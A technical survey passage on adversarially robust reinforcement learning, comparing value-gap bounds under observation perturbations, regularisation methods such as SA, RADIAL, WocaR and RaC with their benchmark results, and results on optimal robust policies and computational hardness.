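This bound is therefore no looser than the reward-based bound if $A_{\max}\le R_{\max}$. If $\gamma A_{\max}$ exceeds $R_{\max}$, its second term alone is larger than the entire reward-based bound. The first condition may hold for a robot that can correct a bad movement at the next step, because its advantages are small, but it usually does not hold for tasks with irreversible failures. In the example with the failed state, the wrong action has an advantage of $-4$ while rewards are $\pm1$, so the bound is 0.24 instead of 0.080.

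Achiam and colleagues had already proved a tighter version. Andam and colleagues use the largest advantage of any action, whereas the earlier paper averages the advantages in each state over the actions of the second policy, here the policy under attack, and uses the largest average. Advantages average to zero under the unperturbed policy, so this largest average is at most $D$ times the span of the action values. The second term then shrinks with the square of the sensitivity, and for small perturbations the first term is nearly the whole bound.

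The second bound of Andam and colleagues uses worst-case advantages, $A_{\mathrm{wc}}=Q_{\pi\circ\nu^*}-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}$:

$$V^\pi-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

This bound is never tighter than the reward-based bound. Let $G$ be the value gap and $C$ the reward-based bound. By the performance-difference identity, the first term equals $-G$, so the inequality is $G\le 2C-G$, which is equivalent to $G\le C$. Since $G\le C$ always holds, $2C-G$ is at least $C$.

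The table compares the bounds for the example with the failed state and for the car at $\gamma=0.9$ when it steers inward with probability 0.52. At that probability, the adversary can change the car's action distribution by 0.04.

| | Failed-state example | Car, $q=0.52$ |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.0792 | 0.40 |
| Span of $Q^\pi$ | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| Rewards only | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| Largest advantage (Andam and colleagues) | 0.24 | 4.1 |
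| Average advantage (Achiam and colleagues) | 0.0816 | 0.69 |
| Worst-case advantage (Andam and colleagues) | 0.0808 | 15.6 |

Evaluating the advantage terms requires the action probabilities under the worst attack or the worst-case action values, neither of which the reward-based bound needs. Methods that train on these terms therefore use approximations. Because the last bound is equivalent to the reward-based one, it is also a weaker explanation for why combining the two penalties helps. If the bound is taken literally, making its first term smaller would widen the gap. The algorithms instead hold the estimated worst-case values fixed and shift probability towards actions for which those values are high.

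### A bound based on beliefs

The bounds so far compare what happens from the same true state with and without an adversary. An agent under attack doesn't know its true state, though, and Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, start from what it does know. It has an observation $s_o$ and a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the true states that could lie behind that observation. They define the adversarial counterfactual error as

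$$V(s_o)-U(b).$$

Here $V(s_o)$ is the value the agent would have if the observation were true and the adversary did not interfere later. $U(b)$ is its value when the true state is distributed according to the belief $b$ and the adversary keeps interfering.

The error $V(s_o)-U(b)$ differs from the value gap and can even have the opposite sign. In the example with the failed state, suppose the agent knows it is in the good state while the adversary shows it the failed one. Then $V(s_o)=-2$ and $U(b)=1.92$, so the error is $-3.92$, even though the adversary has lowered the agent's value by 0.0792.

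Belaire and colleagues approximate the error by a quantity that adds up differences in reward, the cumulative adversarial counterfactual error:

$$\delta(s_o,b)=R(s_o,a)-R(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o',b')\big].$$

$R(b,a)$ is the expected reward of the agent's action $a$ under the belief, and the expectation runs over the next observation and the updated belief. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

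$$\big|V(s_o)-U(b)-\delta(s_o,b)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the largest unperturbed value. $\Xi$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between two predictions of what the agent will see next. One prediction takes the current observation as true and assumes no interference. The other uses the belief and the adversary's actual behaviour. The proof subtracts the Bellman equations for $V$ and $U$. At each step the two predictions change the expected next value by at most $K\,\Xi$, and discounting these errors over the whole trajectory gives the bound.

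The assumptions differ from those of the SA-MDP theorem. The adversary is a fixed, possibly random rule, and calculating the exact belief requires knowing both that rule and the environment's transition probabilities. The policy may use its whole history of observations and actions, which the SA-MDP bound does not allow. The distance $\Xi$ compares predicted observations rather than action distributions, so making the policy less sensitive doesn't necessarily reduce it. Belaire and colleagues regard this part of the error as outside the agent's control and train the agent to reduce $\delta$ instead. To do so, they replace the exact belief with simpler estimates based on the current observation, and the theorem does not directly apply to these estimates.

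When $K$ takes its maximum value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the right-hand side exceeds the largest possible difference between $V$ and $U$ once $\Xi$ is above $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. This threshold is about 1% at $\gamma=0.99$, nearly the same as the threshold for $D$ in the SA-MDP bound. In deterministic environments the condition almost always fails, because each prediction may put all its probability on a different point.

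The car example shows how loose the bound can be. The car steers inward with probability 0.9, and the agent knows that the adversary swaps the two sides. The difference in expected reward is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ at every step, so $\delta=8$. The counterfactual error is also $9-1=8$, so the approximation is exact. But the two predictions of the next observation never agree, so $\Xi=1$ and the bound on the approximation error is $0.9\times9/0.1=81$.

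Total variation is a poor measure here because it treats two different points as completely different, however close they are or however similar their values. Belaire and colleagues therefore prove a second version with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, that the adversary can shift an observation by at most $\varepsilon$, and that the same action from two states within $\varepsilon$ of each other leads to next-state distributions at most $\xi$ apart. Then

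$$\big|V(s_o)-U(b)-\delta(s_o,b)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma L(\xi+\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $\xi$ accounts for the agent's uncertainty about its current state, since every state it considers possible lies within $\varepsilon$ of the observation. The term $\varepsilon$ accounts for the perturbation of the next observation. For the car, both sides of the road have the same unperturbed value, so $L=0$ and the bound is correctly zero. The bound is much less useful near a cliff edge, where $L$ is large because a small change in position separates a high value from a very low one.

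## Training objectives built from the bounds

The bounds on the value gap contain quantities that a designer can estimate while the agent learns, such as how far the action distribution moves within $B(s)$. Three methods turn such quantities into training losses. Each adds a robustness term to the ordinary loss of a reinforcement-learning algorithm,

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\pi),$$

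and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much return the designer will give up for robustness. None of the three trains a separate adversary.

The underlying algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy $\pi_k$ to collect a batch of experience and estimates the advantage $A$ of each action taken. It then updates the policy to a new $\pi$, making actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, by maximising the average of $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho)A)$, where $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_k(a\mid s)$. Clipping $\rho$ to a narrow range around 1 removes the incentive to move $\pi$ far from $\pi_k$ based on one batch.

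### Penalising changes in the action distribution

Zhang and colleagues derived SA (state-adversarial) regularisation from their 2020 bound. Its inputs are the policy network, a batch of visited states and the perturbation set. For each state it looks for the permitted observation that changes the action distribution most, and penalises that change. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each action dimension, the loss is the average KL divergence

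$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SA}}=\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\frac{\|\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big].$$

The output is an ordinary policy network, which needs no extra computation once deployed.

Two variants cover deterministic policies. For DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single continuous action per state, the penalty is the distance between the actions chosen on the true and perturbed observations. For deep Q-networks (DQN), which take the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty compares the values of the originally preferred action and the best alternative on the perturbed observation. This penalty reaches its minimum once the preferred action's value is higher by a small margin throughout $B(s)$.

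### Solving the inner maximisation

A neural network is not a concave function of its input, so there is no quick way to find the exact maximum over $B(s)$. Gradient search moves $\hat s$ uphill in small steps and projects it back into $B(s)$ whenever it leaves. Without noise, a search that started at the true state would stay there, because the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and find ten steps sufficient. The search may still stop at a local maximum, in which case training reduces the largest change the search found while a larger one may remain elsewhere in $B(s)$.

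Interval bounds can greatly overestimate the true maximum, but they never underestimate it. They pass the whole set $B(s)$ through the network, layer by layer, and record a lower and an upper limit for every unit. These limits hold for every permitted observation, so reducing the resulting estimate also limits the true maximum. The estimate can be too high because interval arithmetic treats the units as independent. Suppose two units both compute $1+x$ and the output subtracts one from the other, so that the output is always 0. If $x$ lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, each unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and interval arithmetic gives an output range of $-0.2$ to 0.2. Training against bounds this loose can penalise a policy for changes that no permitted observation could cause. Zhang and colleagues tighten the intervals with linear bounds that track the dependencies between units. An efficient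 implementation takes about three times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

The guarantee did not lead to consistently better agents. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with search and with the bounds, and recorded the average return under the strongest of five attacks. Search scored 1,403 on Hopper and the bounds 1,224. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the scores were 2,468 and 2,076, and on Humanoid 6,074 and 4,690. Unregularised agents scored between 734 and 914. With DDPG, the better method varied by task, and on an inverted pendulum the bounds gave the full score of 1,000 against 423 for search. The advantage of the bounds is that they can prove an attack will not change an agent's action. In the video game Pong, a DQN agent trained with search kept a perfect score under attack, but the bounds could not certify any of its actions as unchangeable.

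### RADIAL

SA regularisation penalises a harmless change of action as heavily as a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use the advantages to tell them apart. Their method, RADIAL, takes the PPO batch together with interval bounds $\underline\pi$ and $\overline\pi$ on each action's probability, and builds a pessimistic policy:

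$$\pi_{\mathrm{pess}}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } A(s,a)\ge0,\\ \overline\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } A(s,a)<0.\end{cases}$$

RADIAL constructs a policy that gives good actions their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest. It evaluates the PPO loss with this policy in place of $\pi$ and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

If a policy chooses a good action (advantage 0.1) with probability 0.9 and a bad action (advantage $-0.9$) with probability 0.1, its average advantage is zero. When a perturbation can lower the good action's probability to 0.7, the pessimistic average is $0.7\times0.1-0.3\times0.9=-0.2$. If the two actions were equally good, both averages would be zero and RADIAL would not penalise the change.

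With three or more actions, the pessimistic probabilities need not sum to 1, and different actions may reach their limits at different false observations. The loss can therefore describe an attack worse than any real one. It can also underestimate the damage from an attack, because the advantages assume that nobody interferes later. The divergence term in Andam and colleagues' advantage bound accounts for later interference, which is why they combine RADIAL with SA regularisation.

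### WocaR

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, include future attacks by learning the worst-case action value itself. Their method is called WocaR, for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning. Let $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that the adversary can make a deterministic policy choose in state $s$. The worst-case action value satisfies

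$$Q_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q_{\mathrm{wc}}(s',a')\Big].$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. For each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, use interval bounds to estimate $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$.
2. Search that set for the action to which a second value network, the worst-case critic, gives the lowest value.
3. Move the critic's estimate for $(s,a)$ towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times that lowest value.
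4. Update the policy to favour actions with a high ordinary advantage and a high worst-case value.

Estimating the worst case this way requires no new experience, because a false observation affects the environment only through the agent's action, and the recorded transitions already show what actions do. However, an adversary may provoke actions that the agent has seldom tried, and the critic has to extrapolate their values. Interval bounds make $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ too large, which pushes the estimate below the true worst case. For continuous actions, step 2 uses 50 steps of gradient descent, which raises the estimate if it fails to find the minimum. Liang and colleagues found that the critic's estimates followed the same trend as actual returns under their strongest attack.

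The full WocaR loss also contains an SA penalty, which Liang and colleagues weight in each state by

$$w(s)=\max_aQ^\pi(s,a)-\min_aQ^\pi(s,a).$$

The weight is the span of the action values, which also multiplies the total variation distance $D(s)$ in the span bound on the value gap. The weighting therefore has good theoretical support. A state where all actions are equally good incurs no penalty. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. The PPO version replaces the span with the difference between the state's ordinary value and its lowest worst-case action value.

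The car on the narrow road shows why worst-case values alone are not enough. When it steers inward with probability 0.9 and the adversary swaps the sides, the worst-case action values are 1.9 for inward and 0.9 for outward. Step 4 therefore pushes the probability of steering inward towards 1, where the worst-case value is zero. This happens because the critic rates actions in the true state, where steering inward is better with or without an adversary. Only the SA penalty moves the policy towards the robust solution, $q=1/2$. Worst-case values help more when the agent can avoid dangerous places altogether. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb.

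### The regularisation weight as a multiplier

Suppose a designer wants the highest return subject to a limit $\Delta$ on some measure $C(\pi)$ of fragility. The Lagrangian is

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\big(C(\pi)-\Delta\big).$$

Fixing the Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a penalty, as it does for the adversary's KL budget. Andam and colleagues point out that a fixed regularisation weight is therefore a fixed multiplier. By choosing the weight, the designer implicitly chooses a limit but does not know its value until training ends.

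For the car, the KL divergence between the action distributions on the two sides is $(2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Maximising the unperturbed value $10q$ minus 0.75 times this penalty gives $q=0.9$ and a value gap of 8. Reducing the gap to 2 requires a weight of about 6.1, which is not obvious from the target. If total variation replaces KL, the objective $10q-\lambda(2q-1)$ is linear in $q$. Any weight below 5 then gives the fully fragile policy ($q=1$), and any weight above 5 gives the fully random one ($q=1/2$), so no fixed weight selects the compromise at $q=0.6$. A multiplier that rises when the gap is above the target and falls when it is below can keep the policy moving around $q=0.6$.

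This soft constraint penalises the policy for being sensitive to perturbations, while the adversary keeps its hard limit $B(s)$. Raising $\lambda$ makes the trained agent more cautious, and raising the attack temperature $\tau$ weakens the adversary it trains against.

### Learning the multiplier

Andam and colleagues update $\lambda$ during training in three methods that they call RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA and RaC-Radial limit the value gap to a fraction $\eta$ of the current unperturbed return:

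$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu^*)\ \le\ \Delta=\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|.$$

With $\eta=0.2$, the agent may lose up to a fifth of its return under the worst attack. A designer can interpret this fraction more easily than a penalty weight, and it does not change with the scale of the rewards. It does depend on their zero point, because adding a constant to every reward changes $J$ but not the gap.

The true gap is unknown, so an upper bound takes its place. RaC-SA uses the reward-based bound $C=\alpha\,\mathbb E[D(s)]$ with $\alpha=2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and RaC-Radial uses the advantage bound. After each batch, the multiplier changes by

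$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\text{step size}\times(C-\Delta)\}.$$

The policy then follows the gradient $\nabla J-\lambda\beta\nabla C$, where $\beta=\|\nabla J\|/\|\nabla C\|$ rescales $\nabla C$ to the length of $\nabla J$ before $\lambda$ weights it. Without this factor, the large constant $\alpha$ would make the robustness term dominate the return. Andam and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at values between 0.05 and 1, and estimate the largest reward and advantage from the current batch instead of the whole state space. They replace total variation with an upper bound based on KL divergence.

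RaC-Mono requires the worst-case return never to fall from one update to the next, rather than limiting the gap. It tests this with a lower bound on the improvement, computed from worst-case advantages. Even an unchanged policy can fail the test. For the car at $q=0.9$, the largest worst-case advantage is 0.9, and the bound on the improvement from leaving the policy unchanged is $8-180\times0.8=-136$ instead of zero. The multiplier then rises until the policy becomes less sensitive, so in such cases RaC-Mono works much like SA regularisation.

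All three methods omit the term that corrects for using a batch from $\pi_k$. For RaC-SA, this term is $2\alpha$ times the average total variation distance between the old and new policies. Andam and colleagues drop it because it makes the updates too conservative, and rely on PPO to keep successive policies close. They prove that the gap can then exceed its limit by at most the dropped amount. This guarantee is vacuous once the average distance reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$, or 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$, because the permitted excess then equals the largest possible gap. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01, which is modest for such algorithms, moves a one-dimensional Gaussian policy by about 0.056 in total variation distance.

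### Results on simulated robots

Andam and colleagues trained all the methods for two million steps, then attacked each agent with a sweep of more than 2,000 learned adversaries from three families. Each cell shows the unperturbed return, followed by the lowest return across the three families.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
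| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR without SA | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

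A learned multiplier improved SA regularisation greatly on Walker2d and clearly on HalfCheetah. On Hopper it slightly lowered the attacked return and cut the unperturbed return by 36%. A RaC method had the best attacked return on each of the three robots, but no single method was best on all three. The lead on Walker2d is small compared with the variation between episodes (the standard deviation is 1,333 for RaC-Radial under its worst attack). RaC-SA took about 19 minutes longer to train than SA, which needed a little over two hours.

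Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR raised the attacked return on every robot. Without the penalty, WocaR had high unperturbed returns but almost no robustness on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, as the car example suggests. Liang and colleagues proposed WocaR with the weighted penalty in its loss, but they also tested it without the penalty on Hopper and reported that it still outperformed agents trained against learned adversaries. The two papers used different networks and attack sweeps, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

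The results are sensitive to the tolerance $\eta$. Under one of the three attacks, RaC-SA on Walker2d scored 4,858 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,564 with 20% and 1,679 with 50%. A lower tolerance did not always help, as RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah scored 888 with 10% and 4,680 with 20%. Andam and colleagues found 20% the most consistent choice. The learned multiplier therefore replaces one setting that needs tuning with three, namely $\eta$, the step size for $\lambda$ and the cap on $\lambda$.

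### How far the results support the bounds

The experiments support the idea that a policy whose actions change little under perturbation loses less return. They are much weaker evidence for the bounds' numerical values, because gradient balancing removes the constant from the policy update. In RaC-SA, multiplying $C$ by any positive number leaves $\beta\nabla C$ unchanged, so $\alpha$ and its factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ affect only how $\lambda$ changes. The policy update uses the ordinary SA penalty with a weight that adapts to the size of the gradients.

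The constraint is also very strict if taken literally. The discounted return cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $C\le\Delta$ requires an average total variation distance of at most $\eta(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 0.1%, which allows a one-dimensional Gaussian policy to shift its mean by only one four-hundredth of a standard deviation. If an agent cannot meet this limit, $\lambda$ rises to its cap and stays there, acting as a fixed multiplier. Results differ between values of $\eta$, which suggests either that $\lambda$ did not stay at its cap in every run or that runs vary a lot by chance. Andam and colleagues plot returns during training, but a plot of $\lambda$ would show which explanation is right.

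The final agents mostly exceeded the loss that their constraint was meant to allow:

| | Tolerated loss $\eta$ | Measured loss, RaC-SA | Measured loss, RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50% (SA), 20% (Radial) | 4% | 37% |
| Hopper | 20% | 53% | 43% |
| Walker2d | 10% | 33% | 17% |

The comparison is inexact because the constraint applies to the discounted return of the stochastic policy used in training, while the measured returns are undiscounted and come from that policy's deterministic version. The total variation bound is also vacuous for deterministic policies. Still, $\eta$ clearly does not work as a guarantee on the deployed agent.

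Other differences between the methods could explain part of the improvement. The SA, RADIAL and WocaR agents faced perturbations that grew slowly and reached full size only after three-quarters of training, whereas the RaC agents faced full-sized perturbations throughout. Andam and colleagues also report the best agent from each hyperparameter search, after first selecting by unperturbed return. For the methods with a fixed penalty weight, that first selection may favour small weights, and therefore fragile agents. Training SA agents with balanced gradients, full-sized perturbations and a fixed $\lambda$ would show how much of the gain comes from learning the multiplier.

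## Whether an optimal robust policy exists and how hard it is to compute

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Under observation attacks, the best policy may have to randomise its actions, as in the car example, and there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove both points with one example in their 2020 paper.

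### A counterexample with three states

One example has three states in a circle, $S_1\to S_2\to S_3\to S_1$, and two actions, stay and move. The agent earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$ and for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. With true observations, the best policy moves in $S_1$ and stays elsewhere, which gives a value of 100 from every state. The adversary cuts this to zero by showing $S_2$ when the agent is in $S_1$, and $S_1$ when it is anywhere else, so the agent always picks the wrong action.

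Any policy that always stays when it sees one observation and always moves when it sees another fails in the same way, which rules out six of the eight deterministic policies. The other two ignore the observation, as do the random policies in the last two rows.

| Policy | Worst-case value from $S_1$ | from $S_2$ | from $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
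| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

From $S_1$, choosing actions by coin toss beats every deterministic policy. No policy is best from all three states, because a policy must stay regardless of what it observes to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, and always staying earns nothing from $S_1$.

With a fixed starting distribution, policies can be ranked by a single number, their worst-case value. Only policies that ignore the observation need to be considered here. Against any other policy, the adversary can always show $S_1$, which makes the agent behave like a policy that uses its $S_1$ probabilities everywhere, and that policy's worst-case value is at least as high. This leaves only the probability of moving to choose. The best choice is about 0.1 if the agent starts in $S_1$ and zero if it starts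 in $S_2$ or $S_3$. For a uniform start it is also zero, with a value of 66.7, but starting probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% are enough to make an occasional move worthwhile.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a best policy exists for any fixed starting distribution in a finite problem, even with several agents. The average worst-case value changes continuously with the policy, and the set of policies is closed and bounded, so some policy attains the maximum. The starting distribution weights the average, so the designer has to decide how much each starting state matters.

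### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

The counterexample depends on an adversary that can make the agent confuse states with different best actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, an extension of their 2024 conference paper, that realistic perturbations seldom do this. For example, changing a few pixels in a video game image does not change where the ball is or which move is best.

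In an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the adversary may show $\hat s$ in state $s$ only if both have the same optimal actions. The ordinary optimal policy therefore still takes an optimal action on every permitted observation, so its value gap is zero. No policy can do better under attack, since none does better without one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy from every state.

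The assumption excludes all the harmful perturbations in the three-state and car examples. For continuous states and finitely many actions, Li and colleagues prove that it can fail only within $\varepsilon$ of a point where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate that these exceptional states have a tiny volume, roughly $\varepsilon^d$ in $d$ dimensions.

That estimate holds if ties occur at finitely many isolated points. However, a tie between two actions is a single equation, $Q^*(s,a_1)=Q^*(s,a_2)$, and its solutions normally form a surface. In a unit cube with 11 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an isolated tie affects one part in 100 billion of the volume, while a flat boundary across the middle affects 10%. Volume can also be a poor measure of how often the agent is near a boundary. For example, a car that keeps to the centre of its lane spends nearly all its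 time close to the boundary between steering left and steering right.

Fortunately, a wrong action near a boundary does little harm if $Q^*$ is smooth. Suppose $Q^*(s,a)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. Let $a$ be the best action in $s$ and $\hat a$ the best action at a false observation $\hat s$ within $\varepsilon$ of it. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)-L\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,a)-L\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a)-2L\varepsilon.$$

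Each mistake loses at most $2L\varepsilon$ in value, so by the performance-difference identity the value gap of the ordinary optimal policy is at most $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound doesn't require the ISA-MDP assumption, and it also holds for continuous actions. The two objectives can therefore conflict substantially only if $Q^*$ is steep, as at a cliff edge, or the perturbations are large.

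Evidence from video games supports Li and colleagues. They trained agents on four Atari games with perturbations of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. In RoadRunner, their agents averaged 49,500 points without an attack and at least 48,050 under either of two attacks. The attacks barely lowered scores in the other three games. They also used interval-type bounds to prove that no permitted perturbation could change the agent's action in 95% to 98% of frames, so a policy can score highly while acting almost identically throughout $B(s)$.

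The case is weaker for simulated robots. Their actions are continuous, so the best action usually shifts slightly with the state and the strict assumption fails almost everywhere. In one version of the method, the lowest return across six attacks was 4% below the unperturbed return on HalfCheetah, 10% below on Walker2d, 38% below on Ant and 55% below on Hopper. These losses could come from a conflict between optimality and robustness or from imperfect training. Even where the two optima coincide, gradient methods often stop at other policies, as Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*.

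### Small average errors can be dangerous

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary agents can be fragile even if the ordinary optimum is robust, because of the way training measures error. Deep Q-networks reduce the average error over visited states, which can be small even when errors in narrow regions are large.

Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the learned values favour the wrong action in ten strips of width 0.0001, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The agent errs in 0.1% of states, so the average error is small. But every state lies within 0.05 of a strip, so an adversary that can perturb the state by 0.05 can cause a mistake anywhere. Making the strips narrower reduces the average error further without removing this danger. Limiting the largest error removes it except near true decision boundaries, because the agent always chooses correctly if every estimate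 is off by less than half the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions.

Li and colleagues build their training method, consistent adversarial robust reinforcement learning (CAR), on an operator for worst-case action values:

$$(\mathcal T_{\mathrm{car}}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s,a')\big)\Big].$$

The agent picks the action that looks best at the false observation, while the adversary evaluates that action in the true state. Since the two objectives differ, this is a bilevel problem rather than a max-min one. The operator is not a contraction, because a small change in $Q$ can switch the chosen action and make the value jump. In an ISA-MDP, $Q^*$ is still a fixed point, and in smooth environments repeatedly applying the operator ends close to it.

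CAR-DQN, the practical algorithm for Q-networks, trains on batches of recorded transitions. For each transition, it searches $B(s)$ for the observation where the network's estimate is furthest from its training target, and it gives more weight to transitions with larger errors. In RoadRunner, agents trained on the ordinary average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under attack. Agents trained with the search but with equal weights scored 40,890 and about 36,700, so the search accounts for most of the robustness. This agrees with the strip example, where a search around any state finds a large error, so even a plain average of the search results would be large. Agents trained only on the worst transition in each batch scored about 25,000 both with and without an attack.

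### Attack is tractable, defence is not

When confusable states have different best actions, finding the best robust policy can be computationally hard. McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is easier. In a finite problem, the best attack on a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. They construct this MDP by splitting each time step into four stages, one each for changes to the state, observation, action and reward, and recording in the attacker's state what has happened so far within the step. The MDP's size is polynomial in the size of the original problem, provided the rewards take finitely many values.

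Finding the best defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and probably none exists. If each $B(s)$ contains exactly one observation, and several states share it, the adversary has no choice to make and the agent faces a POMDP. Finding the best defence is therefore at least as hard as solving every such POMDP. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless defence is NP-hard.

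The problem is just as hard when the perturbation set includes the true state. Suppose states that share an observation are grouped together, and the adversary can show the agent any state in the true state's group, including the true state itself. As in the three-state example, the adversary can always show the same member of a group, so the agent loses nothing by treating all members alike. Finding the best such policy means solving the same POMDP as before.

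Defence becomes tractable if the agent always sees the true state, even if the attacker can change states, actions or rewards. McMahan and colleagues compute an optimal defence in polynomial time when the attacker aims only to lower the agent's return. With a finite horizon, they can do so even when the attacker has goals of its own. If the attacker replaces the agent's actions, for example, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it finds the attacker's best reply to every action in every state, then picks the agent's best action in each state given those replies. The agent has no reason to randomise, because the attacker sees its action before replying.

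Observation attacks are also easy to defend against in some cases. In an ISA-MDP, solving the ordinary MDP is enough. McMahan and colleagues also test a 10-by-10 grid with lava, where the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal policy earns 3 without an attack and −100 under the best observation attack. A policy that takes a path between the two regions still earns 3. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and many practical problems may be much easier.

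### Exchanging max and min

Papers that call a robust policy part of a Nash equilibrium assume that max and min can be exchanged. The exchange is justified in finite games where both players see the true state and may randomise, which is the setting of *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the exchange is valid for attacks on rewards, both for tabular policies and a class of neural networks.

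With perturbed observations and memoryless policies, the equality can fail. Consider an agent that passes through three doors, turning left or right at each. The first door always looks red and the second always looks blue, while the adversary chooses the colour of the third. The agent earns 2 if its first two turns differ and 1 if it turns left at the third door, with no discounting. If it turns left with probability $p$ on red and $q$ on blue, its worst-case return is

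$$2\big[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big]+\min(p,q).$$

The max-min value is 2, which the agent reaches by always turning left on one colour and right on the other. The adversary then shows the second colour at the third door. If the adversary has to commit first, its best choice is to show each colour half the time, and the agent earns the min-max value of 2.5.

The equality fails because a memoryless agent must randomise separately at each door. If it could toss a coin once, before the first door, and use the result to decide which colour means left, it would earn 2.5 in either order of play. With a finite horizon, an agent that remembers its whole history can reproduce any such mixture of policies, so the equality holds. McMahan and colleagues allow policies of this kind when they identify the best defence against a purely hostile attacker with a Nash equilibrium.

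An equilibrium that holds from every starting state at once is a stronger requirement. The agent's policy would need to have the highest worst-case value from every state, and the three-state example shows that a memoryless policy with this property may not exist. Han and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several agents.

### What memory adds

An agent that ignores the colours and only counts doors can do even better. It turns in different directions at the first two doors, turns left at the third, and earns 3.

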